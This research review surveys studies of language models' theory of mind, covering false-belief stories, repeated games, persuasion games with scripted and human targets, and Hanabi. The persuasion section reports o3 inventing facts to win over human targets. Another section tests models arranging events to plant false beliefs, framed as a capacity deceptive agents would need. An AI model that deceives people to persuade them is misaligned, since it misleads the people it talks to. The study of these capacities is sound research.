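A general instruction to reason helped much less than a hint about what to consider. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote several paragraphs about the neighbour's safety and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake. With the hint, it noted that the neighbour didn't know and correctly predicted an offer to help carry the toolbox.

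Running o1 at two levels of effort tests more directly whether models simply reason through too few steps. At the higher level, its accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.2% on behaviour and from 32.5% to 33.3% on judgment, both within the margin of error. In the other models too, the content of the text matters more than its length. On the behaviour questions, o1-preview generated an average of 536 tokens (words or pieces of words) and got 84.1% right, while GPT-4o with the awareness hint generated 230 tokens and got 87.4% right.

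The judgment scores are weaker evidence than they look. In the question, the researchers described Mary as paying for the chips "and not" reporting the mould, and a reader could easily take this to imply that she had considered reporting it. The annotators had checked that the character wouldn't know the crucial fact and that each action fitted only one state of knowledge, but not the verdict on whether the action was reasonable.

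In one story, William has an infected spider bite hidden under his clothes. A coworker invites him to a volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied that, whatever the coworker knew, it isn't reasonable to expect enthusiasm without allowing for reasons to decline. This answer counts as an error, though many people might agree with it.

Gu and colleagues tried other wordings, and none raised the three models above 30%. But every rewording of the question that they list still contrasts what the person did with what a better-informed person would have done. The behaviour question doesn't have this problem, so the drop from about 97% to about 60% on that question is the safer result.

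### An opponent who always plays rock

In SimpleToM the model comments on Mary without dealing with her, so even the behaviour question tests only literal theory of mind. To test whether a model's own actions suit its partner, Riemer and colleagues had models play simple games for 100 rounds at a time. They define the literal loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Literal}} = \mathbb{D}\big(\phi(a_1, \dots, a_T),\ \phi(\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_T)\big)$$

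Here $a_t$ is the partner's actual move in round $t$, and $\hat a_t$ is the move the model predicted. The function $\phi$ converts each move into what the researcher wants the model to predict, such as a goal or a belief, and $\mathbb{D}$ measures the difference between the two results. In these experiments, $\phi$ leaves the moves unchanged, and $\mathbb{D}$ is the percentage of wrong predictions.

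The functional measure is regret, the number of points a player missed. To compare the two abilities, Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If the model acts on what it predicts, its regret should be about the same as this player's.

Against the opponent who always plays rock, Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of moves correctly, so it was wrong about three times in 100 rounds. If it wrongly predicts scissors, its best reply is rock, which ties and scores 1 point less than a win. If it wrongly predicts paper, its best reply is scissors, which loses and scores 2 points less than a win. At an average of 1.5 points per error, following its predictions would have left it about 5 points short of a perfect score over 100 rounds. It actually fell 97 points short, about as many as a player choosing at random.

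The table gives the same comparison for other players, against opponents who always repeat one move. The last row shows a simple program that counts past moves and learns by trial and error which replies win.

| Player | Correct predictions | Points missed per 100 rounds if it had followed its predictions | Points actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 5 | 97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 5 | 54 |
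| Llama 3 70B | 72.4% | 41 | 44 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 91.1% | 13 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 63.7% | 54 | 7 |
| Counting program | 97.4% | 4 | 8 |

The first row shows a very large gap, an example of the general pattern that van Duijn and colleagues call the knowing-doing gap. In this game, the gap nearly disappears in the two newer non-reasoning models, Llama 3 and Mistral Large 2. Llama 3 lost points mainly because it predicted badly.

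The gap also depends on how Riemer and colleagues obtained the predictions. For Llama 2 and Mixtral, they gave the model a record of the game that ended just before the opponent's next move, and took the most likely continuation as its prediction. After dozens of lines in which the opponent makes the same choice, a model can fill in the next one without forming any view of the opponent. When they instead asked Mixtral what the opponent would do, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When they also told it to think step by step, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about what guessing would give. So some of the knowledge that Mixtral seemed to have but not use was probably just an ability to continue repetitive text.

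The distilled DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained to imitate the full one, has the opposite problem. It played slightly better than the counting program but predicted far worse. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling and suggest that training a model to reason may reduce its ability to predict. The model may instead have found the winning move by trial and error. It also had the advantage of playing with the moves' real names, which the researchers replaced with neutral letters when testing Llama 3.

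The model did much worse when the opponent adapted. Against an opponent that always played whatever would have beaten the model's previous move, it missed 91 points per 100 rounds, compared with 22 for the counting program. It predicted only 38.6% of that opponent's moves. The model failed to understand the opponent, so this isn't an example of the knowing-doing gap.

### Predicting before choosing

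Rock-paper-scissors is purely competitive, whereas Battle of the Sexes rewards coordination. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. In Riemer and colleagues' version, a player gets 10 points when both choose that player's favourite, 7 when both choose the other's favourite, and nothing when they choose differently. People who play repeatedly often settle on taking turns getting their favourite.

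Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 two-player games for ten rounds each. The models did well in games that reward self-interest and poorly in games that require coordination. In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 played a simple partner that alternated between the two options, starting with the one that gave GPT-4 the higher payoff. GPT-4 kept choosing that option. With payoffs of 10 and 7, this earns 50 points over ten rounds, while taking turns would earn 85. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels, the units and the payoffs.

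GPT-4 was then also asked to predict its partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it only watched the game. So it had recognised the pattern but wasn't following it. When it was asked to predict before choosing, it began taking turns in round 6.

This is the clearest case of a model that had the relevant knowledge and used it once prompted, but it is a small one. Akata and colleagues allowed the model only one token per answer, so it had no room to work anything out unless it was asked a separate question. Repeating its favourite option may also have been more reasonable than it looks, because a stubborn player can sometimes get a partner to give in, and GPT-4 had no information showing that this partner never would.

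GPT-4 could also use information about a partner when it had it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. After one betrayal, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though its partner cooperated in every later round. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3.

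Predicting first helped less reliably in Riemer and colleagues' longer games. With Llama 3, it reduced the points missed per 100 rounds from 44 to 26 in rock-paper-scissors and from 100 to 55 in the prisoner's dilemma. In Battle of the Sexes, the points missed rose from 139 to 161, and to 344 when the researchers gave Llama 3 the more accurate predictions it had made by continuing the record.

Even when told what the partner would do next, Llama 3 missed 24 points per 100 rounds in rock-paper-scissors, 134 in Battle of the Sexes and 84 in the prisoner's dilemma. The counting program, which had to learn both the partner's habits and the payoffs, missed 8, 21 and 9 in the same games.

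This result may not show that the model can't turn knowledge of a partner into a suitable action, because the basic prompt doesn't state that the aim is to earn points. It contains the rules, the record of play and the question of which option the model chooses. When the researchers added the aim, the losses fell to 15, 79 and 77. The missing aim matters most in the prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal earns more whatever the partner does. A model that misses points there may have understood its partner and preferred to cooperate.

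Llama 3 also seems to have had trouble with the payoffs. When the researchers removed them from this last prompt, the loss fell further, to 10 in rock-paper-scissors and 24 in the prisoner's dilemma, although it rose slightly to 88 in Battle of the Sexes. Without the record of past rounds, the model did much worse in both rock-paper-scissors and Battle of the Sexes. It was apparently copying what had worked before because it couldn't reliably work out the best reply from the rules. This weakness has more to do with reading a table of numbers than with understanding a partner.

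Later models vary widely in the same kind of game. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that in repeated games of Battle of the Sexes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. The experiment measured only how well the players' choices matched, so a model that failed may have mispredicted its partner's choice, or predicted it correctly and still insisted on its own favourite.

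### Do predictions and inferences come from one model of the mind?

A person who understands how beliefs lead to actions can predict what someone will do from what they believe, and infer what they believe from what they do. Suppose you know that Jason hates oranges. If he thinks a box is full of them, you expect him to walk past it, and if you see him walk past it, you can guess what he thinks is inside. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent in this way, using the May 2024 version in November 2024. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the same version almost always correctly identified what the characters were unaware of, but predicted their behaviour no better than chance.

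In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt describes what each container holds, what Jason believes it holds and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. There are 243 prompts, one for each combination. Jason should walk to the basket only if he believes that the box has only fruit he dislikes and that the basket has something better, so "box" is the right answer about 85% of the time. GPT-4o correctly predicted "basket" in some of the other cases. Overall, its predictions matched a model of human reasoning more closely than they matched simpler models, including versions that ignored beliefs or desires and a rule of always answering "box".

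The researchers then translated every case into a new setting, a film festival where one film starts in five minutes and another in 90, with genres in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. Someone who applied the same principles to both settings should give answers with a correlation close to 1. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.48 when it predicted actions, 0.78 when it inferred beliefs from actions, 0.18 when it inferred desires, and 0.39 when it had to infer both together.

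GPT-4o might still have had a separate but consistent theory for each setting. To check, the researchers used Bayes' rule to work out which inferences its own predictions implied:

$$P(m \mid a, n) \propto P(a, n \mid m)\, P(m)$$

Here $m$ is the mental state to be inferred (such as what Jason believes), $a$ is the action he took, and $n$ is the set of mental states already known (such as what he likes). If GPT-4o predicts that people with a certain belief usually go to the basket, then it should rate that belief as more likely after seeing someone go to the basket.

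In a more lenient check, the researchers took the belief or desire GPT-4o had inferred and put it back into the prediction task. If GPT-4o explains a trip to the basket by saying that Jason expects oranges in the box, it should predict that someone who expects oranges in the box will go to the basket. On both checks and in both settings, GPT-4o's answers fell short of the near-perfect agreement the researchers required. They conclude that its predictions and inferences don't come from a single causal model of how minds produce behaviour.

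The two settings may not be comparable, because walking 50 steps for a better piece of fruit is a small nuisance, while waiting an extra 85 minutes for a better film can spoil an evening. Someone with one consistent theory could reasonably expect Jason to walk but not wait. Muchovej and colleagues think the change from effort to time probably made GPT-4o's predictions match the model of human reasoning less well. This difference doesn't affect the consistency checks, which compare GPT-4o's predictions with each other within a single setting.

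Near-perfect agreement is a demanding standard, though, and the researchers deliberately didn't use people as the benchmark, so the result doesn't show how much more consistent people would be. They also measured the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to its answers without reasoning first. They tested only this model, though they expect others to be similar. The result is good evidence that the quick answers of a 2024 model didn't come from a unified theory of mind, but it is weak evidence about reasoning models.

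### A missing ability, a missed cue or an unclear question

A model that can identify what someone believes but doesn't use that information may be unable to work out what follows from the belief. It may instead have that ability but not notice that the belief matters, or it may have misunderstood what the researcher wanted. Each explanation fits some of the results.

Results on the SimpleToM behaviour questions mostly support the missed-cue explanation. When Gu and colleagues reminded GPT-4o of its own answer about awareness, its score rose by 33 percentage points, although the reminder contained nothing it hadn't already worked out. The reminder would not have helped if GPT-4o had been unable to infer "the neighbour will offer to help" from "the neighbour doesn't know about the snake". Akata and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4, which started taking turns once it had to state its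 prediction first. These findings also limit what we can conclude from Muchovej and colleagues' result. GPT-4o may have no single theory linking beliefs to behaviour when it answers immediately, but it can usually make the link in writing when someone directs it to the right fact.

One could object that the hints give away the hard part of the task. Pi and colleagues' most helpful addition to the transparent-bag stories nearly stated the answer. A hint to consider what each person is aware of gives away less, because the model still has to work out who knows what and what they will do. But it does tell the model which facts to think about, and picking those out unprompted is arguably a large part of understanding other people. On that view, a model that misses a relevant fact without a hint has failed at theory of mind, though this failure is easier to fix than a missing ability.

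Unclear questions probably explain much of the trouble with SimpleToM's judgments and some of the points Llama 3 lost in the games. They can't explain the trouble with the behaviour questions, where the model only has to say whether Mary will pay. The evidence for a missing ability is strongest in rock-paper-scissors against an adaptive opponent, which even the distilled DeepSeek-R1 could neither predict nor consistently beat. But in Battle of the Sexes, with an adaptive partner that copied its previous move, the same model predicted 94.5% of moves and missed fewer than 5 points per 100 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 88.9% of such a partner's moves but still did far worse than the counting program, which looks more like a failure to use its predictions.

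Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction alone is enough for some purposes, such as advising a person who then decides what to do. It isn't enough for an agent that acts by itself. In a negotiation, or in household tasks like those in the test set EnactToM, nobody tells the agent when it matters that a partner doesn't know something. Gu and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that has read that a restaurant's burgers contain a banned growth hormone. Its user, a professional athlete, eats there regularly and hasn't heard about it. If the assistant assumes he knows about the hormone, it will expect him to refuse the burger and won't warn him.

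## Persuasion and other tasks that require acting on a person's beliefs

To change someone's mind, it helps to know what they believe and want, and often the only way to find out is to ask. Story tests supply these facts, and in rock-paper-scissors a player can learn an opponent's habits by watching. Since 2025, researchers have built tasks in which a model has to find out about another mind or get it to adopt a particular belief. OpenAI's early reasoning models were bad at finding out about other minds, but one of them persuaded real people at least as often as human persuaders did, so persuasion may need less insight into the other person than one would expect.

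### A target that answers only when asked

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which a persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. In one example, the proposals concern AI, and each one raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and has eight turns to persuade the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five of the effects and has its own likes and dislikes.

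The target is a simple program. It gives each proposal $p$ a score by adding up the effects it knows about:

$$V(p) = \sum_{a} v(a)\, u(p,a)\, k(p,a)$$

Here $v(a)$ is 1 if the target likes attribute $a$ (such as safety), −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it is indifferent. $u(p,a)$ is 1 if proposal $p$ raises that attribute, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it doesn't change it, and $k(p,a)$ is 1 if the target knows this and 0 if it doesn't. The target chooses the proposal with the highest score. In a tie, it stays with whichever of the tied proposals it preferred first.

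Suppose the target likes all three attributes and starts out preferring C. The persuader mentions that A speeds up development, which adds a point to A, and that C reduces safety, which takes a point from C. The target switches to A. If the persuader then adds that B increases both speed and trust, B gains two points and the target switches to B. In every game, the persuader fails by saying either nothing or everything.

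The target answers truthfully when the persuader asks what it knows or likes, but never volunteers anything. It believes whatever it hears, and persuaders can't give it false information about the proposals. GPT-4o sorts each incoming message into disclosures and questions, and the target replies from a script, so flattery and eloquence have no effect on it.

A persuader who discloses facts at random will occasionally win. Two of the nine facts are needed, two are harmful and five make no difference, so the chance of winning after $n$ random disclosures is

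$$P_{\text{win}} = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n \left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance of then disclosing both needed facts. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10% and counted only scores reliably above that as better than chance.

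In the hidden version of the game, the persuader has to ask what the target knows and likes. In the revealed version, which serves as the control, the persuader can see all this from the start and can win with one well-chosen message. In both versions, the persuader has to work out which two facts to disclose.

Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people, who played about 200 games of each version, and compared them with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024. In the hidden version, people won 29% of their games, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview (p = 0.006, meaning a gap this large would rarely arise by chance). In the revealed version, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%.

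The paper's figures for o1-preview in the hidden version don't quite agree. A gap of 11 points puts it at about 18%, but the reported gain of 68% from the hidden to the revealed version would put it at about 10%. It did worse than people on either figure, and the researchers couldn't show that it did better than chance.

Like o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that did well in the revealed version, winning around 70% of games. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, which aren't reasoning models, won 20% or less even in that version. All the models did about equally badly in the hidden version. Training a model to reason at length seems to have helped it a great deal in working out what to say, but hardly at all in finding out what it needed to know.

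o1-preview's main problem was that it disclosed facts before asking about them. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. A persuader can't take back a disclosure, and a target that has learned too much permanently settles on the option that is best for itself. People also gained more from longer conversations. Their success rate rose from zero after the first message to about 20% by the third and 29% by the eighth, while the models did no better with eight messages than with one.

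Still, 29% is a poor score for something people are supposed to be good at, and oddly, they did no better when they were given the answers. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants never fully understood the instructions, and a player may have to track up to 17 pieces of information. Some people won every game and others won none. People probably lead in the hidden version more because they tend to ask questions than because they are especially good at using the answers.

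### Making the model ask

Four variants of the hidden version help show whether o1-preview was unable to ask or didn't think to. One variant removed all talk of minds and described the target as an automated system, and another added a hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences. Both made o1-preview ask more often but did not clearly raise its success rate.

The other two variants helped a lot. After reading one complete example of a well-played game, o1-preview won 60% of the time, up from 20%. When a fixed format made it choose on every turn between disclosing something and asking something, it won 80%, about as often as in the revealed version. Each variant had only 20 games, but an improvement that large is unlikely to be luck. The model could ask questions and use the answers once the prompt made asking one of two explicit options. This resembles the missed cues in SimpleToM,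 where models often needed only a reminder of what a character didn't know.

The same help did much less for other models. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the fixed format. The non-reasoning models asked far more questions, in some cases in every game, but won no more often, so a missed cue can't fully explain their losses.

### The same game with human targets

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with a newer reasoning model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. They then replaced the program with people. In one experiment, the human targets acted on likes and dislikes the researchers assigned them, and could earn a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit these preferences. In another, the targets acted on their own views, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the persuader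 won.

| Target | People, hidden | People, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own views | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than o1-preview. It asked 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people, but it also disclosed 5.3 facts to their 2.5, often before it had the answers. In one game, it opened by praising A for speeding up development and raising public trust. In its fourth message, it asked about the target's preferences and learned that the target disliked both. It then tried to recover by claiming that A's effect on safety was a "10-point swing". This made no difference to the target, because effects in the game have a direction but no size.

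When persuading people who had been assigned preferences, o3 won half of its hidden games while asking an average of only 0.4 questions per game. It clearly outperformed human persuaders in the revealed version, but its lead in the hidden version was within the margin of error.

The 94% figure is the least reliable because it comes from 17 wins in 18 games. The researchers had discarded every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned or estimated preferences, which removed 224 of 422 games from the last experiment. When they included the discarded games, o3 still beat human persuaders in the revealed version, but seeing the target's views no longer gave it a reliable advantage over not seeing them.

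Did the persuaders need a model of the target at all? To find out, Moore and colleagues took the conversations with human targets and calculated what the scripted program would have chosen after the same disclosures. With assigned preferences and the hidden version, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was a person or o3. The persuaders had hardly ever found the right combination of facts, and they won anyway. (These figures are rough, because GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 messages containing disclosures in a sample that a person checked.)

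Persuaders may have asked human targets fewer questions because people volunteer information, such as which option they would like to hear more about. That can't explain why the persuaders won, because a persuader who had used this information to pick the right facts would have convinced the program too. Ties probably explain some of the wins. In a tie, the program keeps its first choice, while a person may go along with the persuader if they lose nothing by it. The human targets' choices were worth at least as much to them as the program's choices would have been, so they weren't simply being fooled.

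Judging from the transcripts, another reason may be that o3 made things up. In a conversation about ocean energy, it told its target that the turbines would shelter fish and that 2% of revenue would go to restoring kelp and coral, although the game specifies only whether each proposal is good or bad for marine life. Invented details can make a proposal sound better to almost anyone, so using them doesn't require knowing much about the listener.

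So these people could be persuaded without asking much about what they knew or wanted. Human persuaders seem to have noticed this, since they asked the program about six questions per game but asked other people fewer than two. Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal understanding of minds and use it when they need to, while o3 relies on associations between situations and arguments that tend to work. They accept that o3 may instead have trouble planning over several steps, or be badly suited to a partner that never volunteers information. This more modest explanation is at least as plausible, because o1-preview succeeded when it was given an explicit choice between asking and disclosing.

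### Information and personal appeal

Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 persuaded people by giving them large amounts of information. Larger studies give this idea some support. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) analysed 91,000 conversations and found that each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.3 percentage points of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, but coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

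The explanation fits o3's games less well. When the researchers controlled for the number of facts disclosed and message length, o3 still led when preferences were assigned, and longer messages were associated with less success.

Knowing the listener can still help. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic appeals for donations with appeals tailored to the reader in two studies. The tailored appeals raised more money in only one of the studies, and appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones.

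### Arranging what someone sees

People also influence each other's beliefs without saying anything, for example by leaving a letter where someone will find it. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a variation on the Sally and Anne story. The model has to arrange events so that Sally ends up with a belief the researchers have specified, rather than say where she will look.

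In one example, the model must end with Olivia in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, while Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. The model can move people and objects between rooms, put objects in containers and change their settings. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then take the laptop to reception. Olivia doesn't see the last step, so she still believes the laptop is in the break room. Characters go wherever the model sends them and form beliefs only from what they see.

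Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve second-order beliefs. The 600 tasks are set in places such as a hospital and a hotel, and 440 involve at least one false belief. Forty people each did 15 tasks on a screen where they could drag characters and objects. The researchers also gave the models a question version of every task, in which they read a finished story that met the same goals and answered questions about who believed what. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model or group completed.

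| Model or group | True beliefs only | False beliefs | Questions about the same false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 88% | 0% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 86% | 0% | 7% |

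GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human group. It was 25 points ahead on the false-belief tasks and level with people on the true-belief tasks. The older Haiku models also did as well as people on the true-belief tasks, but they passed only one of their 880 combined attempts at false-belief tasks. A model can probably pass many true-belief tasks by moving everything to the right place in full view of everyone, without keeping track of who knows what.

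Slater and colleagues think it is good for safety that false beliefs are harder to bring about, since a deceptive agent would need that skill. But this protection was already small in GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, where the difference was only 8 points, compared with 35 for people. The experiment also measures only whether a model can create a false belief when told to, not when it would choose to.

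The last two columns are relevant to the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much better at answering questions about false beliefs than at creating false beliefs. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, though it completed 74 tasks whose questions it had failed and failed 62 whose questions it had answered correctly. Slater and colleagues can't say why, but they suggest that newer models may handle tasks better in an agent's format because companies increasingly train them to act as agents.

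The lead over people deserves some caution because the participants had only one attempt at each task, with an unfamiliar interface. The researchers had already abandoned a text-only version because people did unexpectedly badly on it. They also report that GPT-5's performance depended more on the setting than people's did. But on false beliefs, its pass rate varied by only about 4 percentage points between settings, which could easily be due to chance with 88 such tasks in each.

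### Knowing what one doesn't know

Slater and colleagues' models had full information about the rooms. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) also examined whether a model notices that it lacks information itself. The model plays a game between two teams of two. It reads who was in a room while objects went in and out of containers, and which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model may ask or tell another player something, which deducts half a point, or pass, which deducts nothing.

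The best move depends on what each player knows. The model should tell a teammate who left before someone swapped the contents, but it loses half a point for telling one who saw everything. If the model has to answer and was outside while others stayed in the room, Ackerman's scoring requires it to ask its teammate.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent models matched the ten human players at judging what others knew, but none did much better than chance at judging its own knowledge. With reasoning, the best recent models did almost perfectly on everything. The table shows average scores without reasoning for a few of the more capable models, in the original game and in two control experiments.

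| What the model must keep track of | Choosing a move | Choosing with everyone's knowledge listed | Answering a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53% | 92% | 62% |
| Whether its teammate knows them | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 97% | nearly 100% |

In the last row, the direct question was what a mistaken teammate believed, much as in the Sally story. Claude Opus 4.6 answered it correctly every time but chose the right move in only 60% of cases. In one game, it gave up half a point to tell its teammate about an orange that the teammate had seen go into the bag. With reasoning, it took this into account and passed. The capable models did well when given a list of who knew what, so their main difficulty was working this out from the story in time to act on it. The list made little difference for most of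 the weakest models.

When the game tests whether a model knows what is in the box, its scoring can reward guessing. Suppose someone puts an apple in the box, the model leaves while the others stay, and nobody mentions any further change. Asking guarantees a point but uses up half a point, for a net gain of half a point. Passing earns a full point if the apple is still there, so the model should pass whenever it thinks this is more likely than not. Some of the failures may therefore have been reasonable guesses. The direct question avoids this problem because the model only has to say whether it knows the contents for certain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 still got just 52.5% right, so the weakness seems to be real even if the game exaggerates it.

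### From o3 to newer models

In the hidden version of MindGames, a persuader must also notice that it doesn't know the target's preferences, or it has no reason to ask for them. On that test, o3, the newest model Moore and colleagues tried, had the same weakness as o1-preview. GPT-5 can plan how to produce a belief, and the best recent models, when they reason first, recognise their ignorance and ask. These results make it likely that newer models would do better at MindGames. However, Ackerman's game lists asking as one of three possible moves, and a similar prompt was enough to raise o1-preview's score from 20% to 80%. None of these experiments tested whether a model newer than o3 would think of asking in an open conversation.

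The results also depend on how the researchers programmed the simulated listener. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to simulated listeners who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability, but it often succeeded with those who followed other rules. A model's score with one kind of simulated listener is therefore a poor guide to how it would do with another kind, and an even poorer guide to how it would do with a person.

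The programmed targets are never suspicious. The target in MindGames does not account for what the persuader might be withholding, although the persuader wins by withholding facts, and Slater and colleagues' characters do not question why someone wants them out of the room. Neither has goals of its own, as the other side in a negotiation would. The human targets could have become suspicious, but each game was a single conversation between strangers. A colleague who later learned of the withheld facts might not believe the persuader's next message.

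## Hanabi and other cooperative games

Researchers have mostly used the card game Hanabi to study cooperation without conflicting interests. Its players may tell each other so little that they have to infer what each hint is meant to convey. Most 2024 models could barely finish a game. The best reasoning models of 2025 scored 15 to 18 points out of 25, about as well as the weaker human players, but scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the game.

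### What a hint says and what it means

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for every card they place. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or one number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard restores one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and losing all three ends the game. Otherwise the game ends when the stacks are complete, or one round after the deck runs out.

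In a test question from Agashe and colleagues, the game has just started, and Alice sees that Bob holds a red 3, a white 1, a green 3, a white 4 and a blue 4. Only the white 1 is playable. If Alice says "white", she has to point to two cards, and Bob can't tell whether either is a 1. If she says "1", she points to only that card. Bob doesn't know its colour, but all the stacks are empty, so any 1 is playable.

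In this case Bob only has to take the hint literally. But suppose Alice gives the same hint later, when every stack except white already has its 1. Only three of the 11 remaining 1s are white, so if Bob takes the hint literally, his card has about a 27% chance of being playable (ignoring the cards he can see elsewhere). But Alice would hardly have used a hint token to point out a useless card, so Bob should conclude that he has a white 1 and play it. Alice has to foresee that he will read the hint this way, which takes second-order reasoning about what Bob will think she means. If he also held a red 1, which is no longer playable, her hint would point to both cards, and he might play the wrong one.

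Two recent models made almost exactly this mistake in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three numbers and a single life. The yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT 5.2 held a spare yellow 1, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1, and a red 1 it knew nothing about. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1", expecting GPT 5.2 to notice that the hint gave new information only about the red card and to play that card. GPT 5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner wouldn't point to a card the team no longer needed, so it concluded that both 1s were playable. It played the older one, which was yellow, and lost the team's only life.

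Many human players make the same assumption as GPT 5.2 and call it the Good Touch principle. Gemini 3 Pro's reading was also sensible, but the two models had not agreed on which to use. Partners who reason about each other to different depths can misunderstand each other in a similar way. A hint of "red" would have pointed only to the right card, though GPT 5.2 would have had to trust that it was a 1.

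Experienced players prevent such accidents by learning shared conventions, so a high Hanabi score reflects practice as well as insight into a partner. Conventions also seem to matter for models. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) reports that conventions improved play more than any change to a single agent, including giving it a graph of who knows what.

### Understanding the game and choosing a move

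Agashe and colleagues wrote questions about 66 game situations, 28 from Hanabi, 25 from the cooking game Overcooked and 13 from two chase games. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the state of the game. The models generally did worse on questions about the partner's intentions or needs, and all scored below 40% on choosing the best next move. Some of the freely downloadable models did worse than random guessing at choosing moves.

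Models scored lower on planning with a partner than on understanding the game, but some of this drop probably comes from the planning questions being harder to guess. A sample question about the state of an Overcooked kitchen has five possible answers, while a sample Hanabi position offers 16 moves, so guessing would be right 20% of the time on the first and about 6% on the second. This difference can't explain why some models did worse than chance.

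Models also played whole games of Hanabi with copies of themselves. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.3 points, GPT-4o 8.3, GPT-3.5 1.3 and Mixtral 8x7B 0.3. Programs trained specifically for Hanabi average about 24.

GPT-4-turbo needed considerable help to average 13.3 points. The prompt listed the next playable card of each colour, because models often failed to work this out from the stacks. Before each move, the model was separately prompted to explain its partner's last action and suggest what the partner needed to know. After choosing a move, it was prompted again to check that the move followed the rules and wouldn't end the game immediately. Without the step for interpreting the partner, the average fell to 10.3. Without either step, it fell to 4.3, and the team lost all three lives in every game.

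GPT-4-turbo could use a partner's intentions when prompted to consider them, much as GPT-4 started taking turns in Battle of the Sexes once it had to predict its partner's move. But catching blunders produced the larger gain. Agashe and colleagues didn't test the interpreting step without the check for blunders, so we can't tell whether interpreting alone would have helped a model that was still making them. The interpreting step also included suggesting which hint to give next, which is part of planning.

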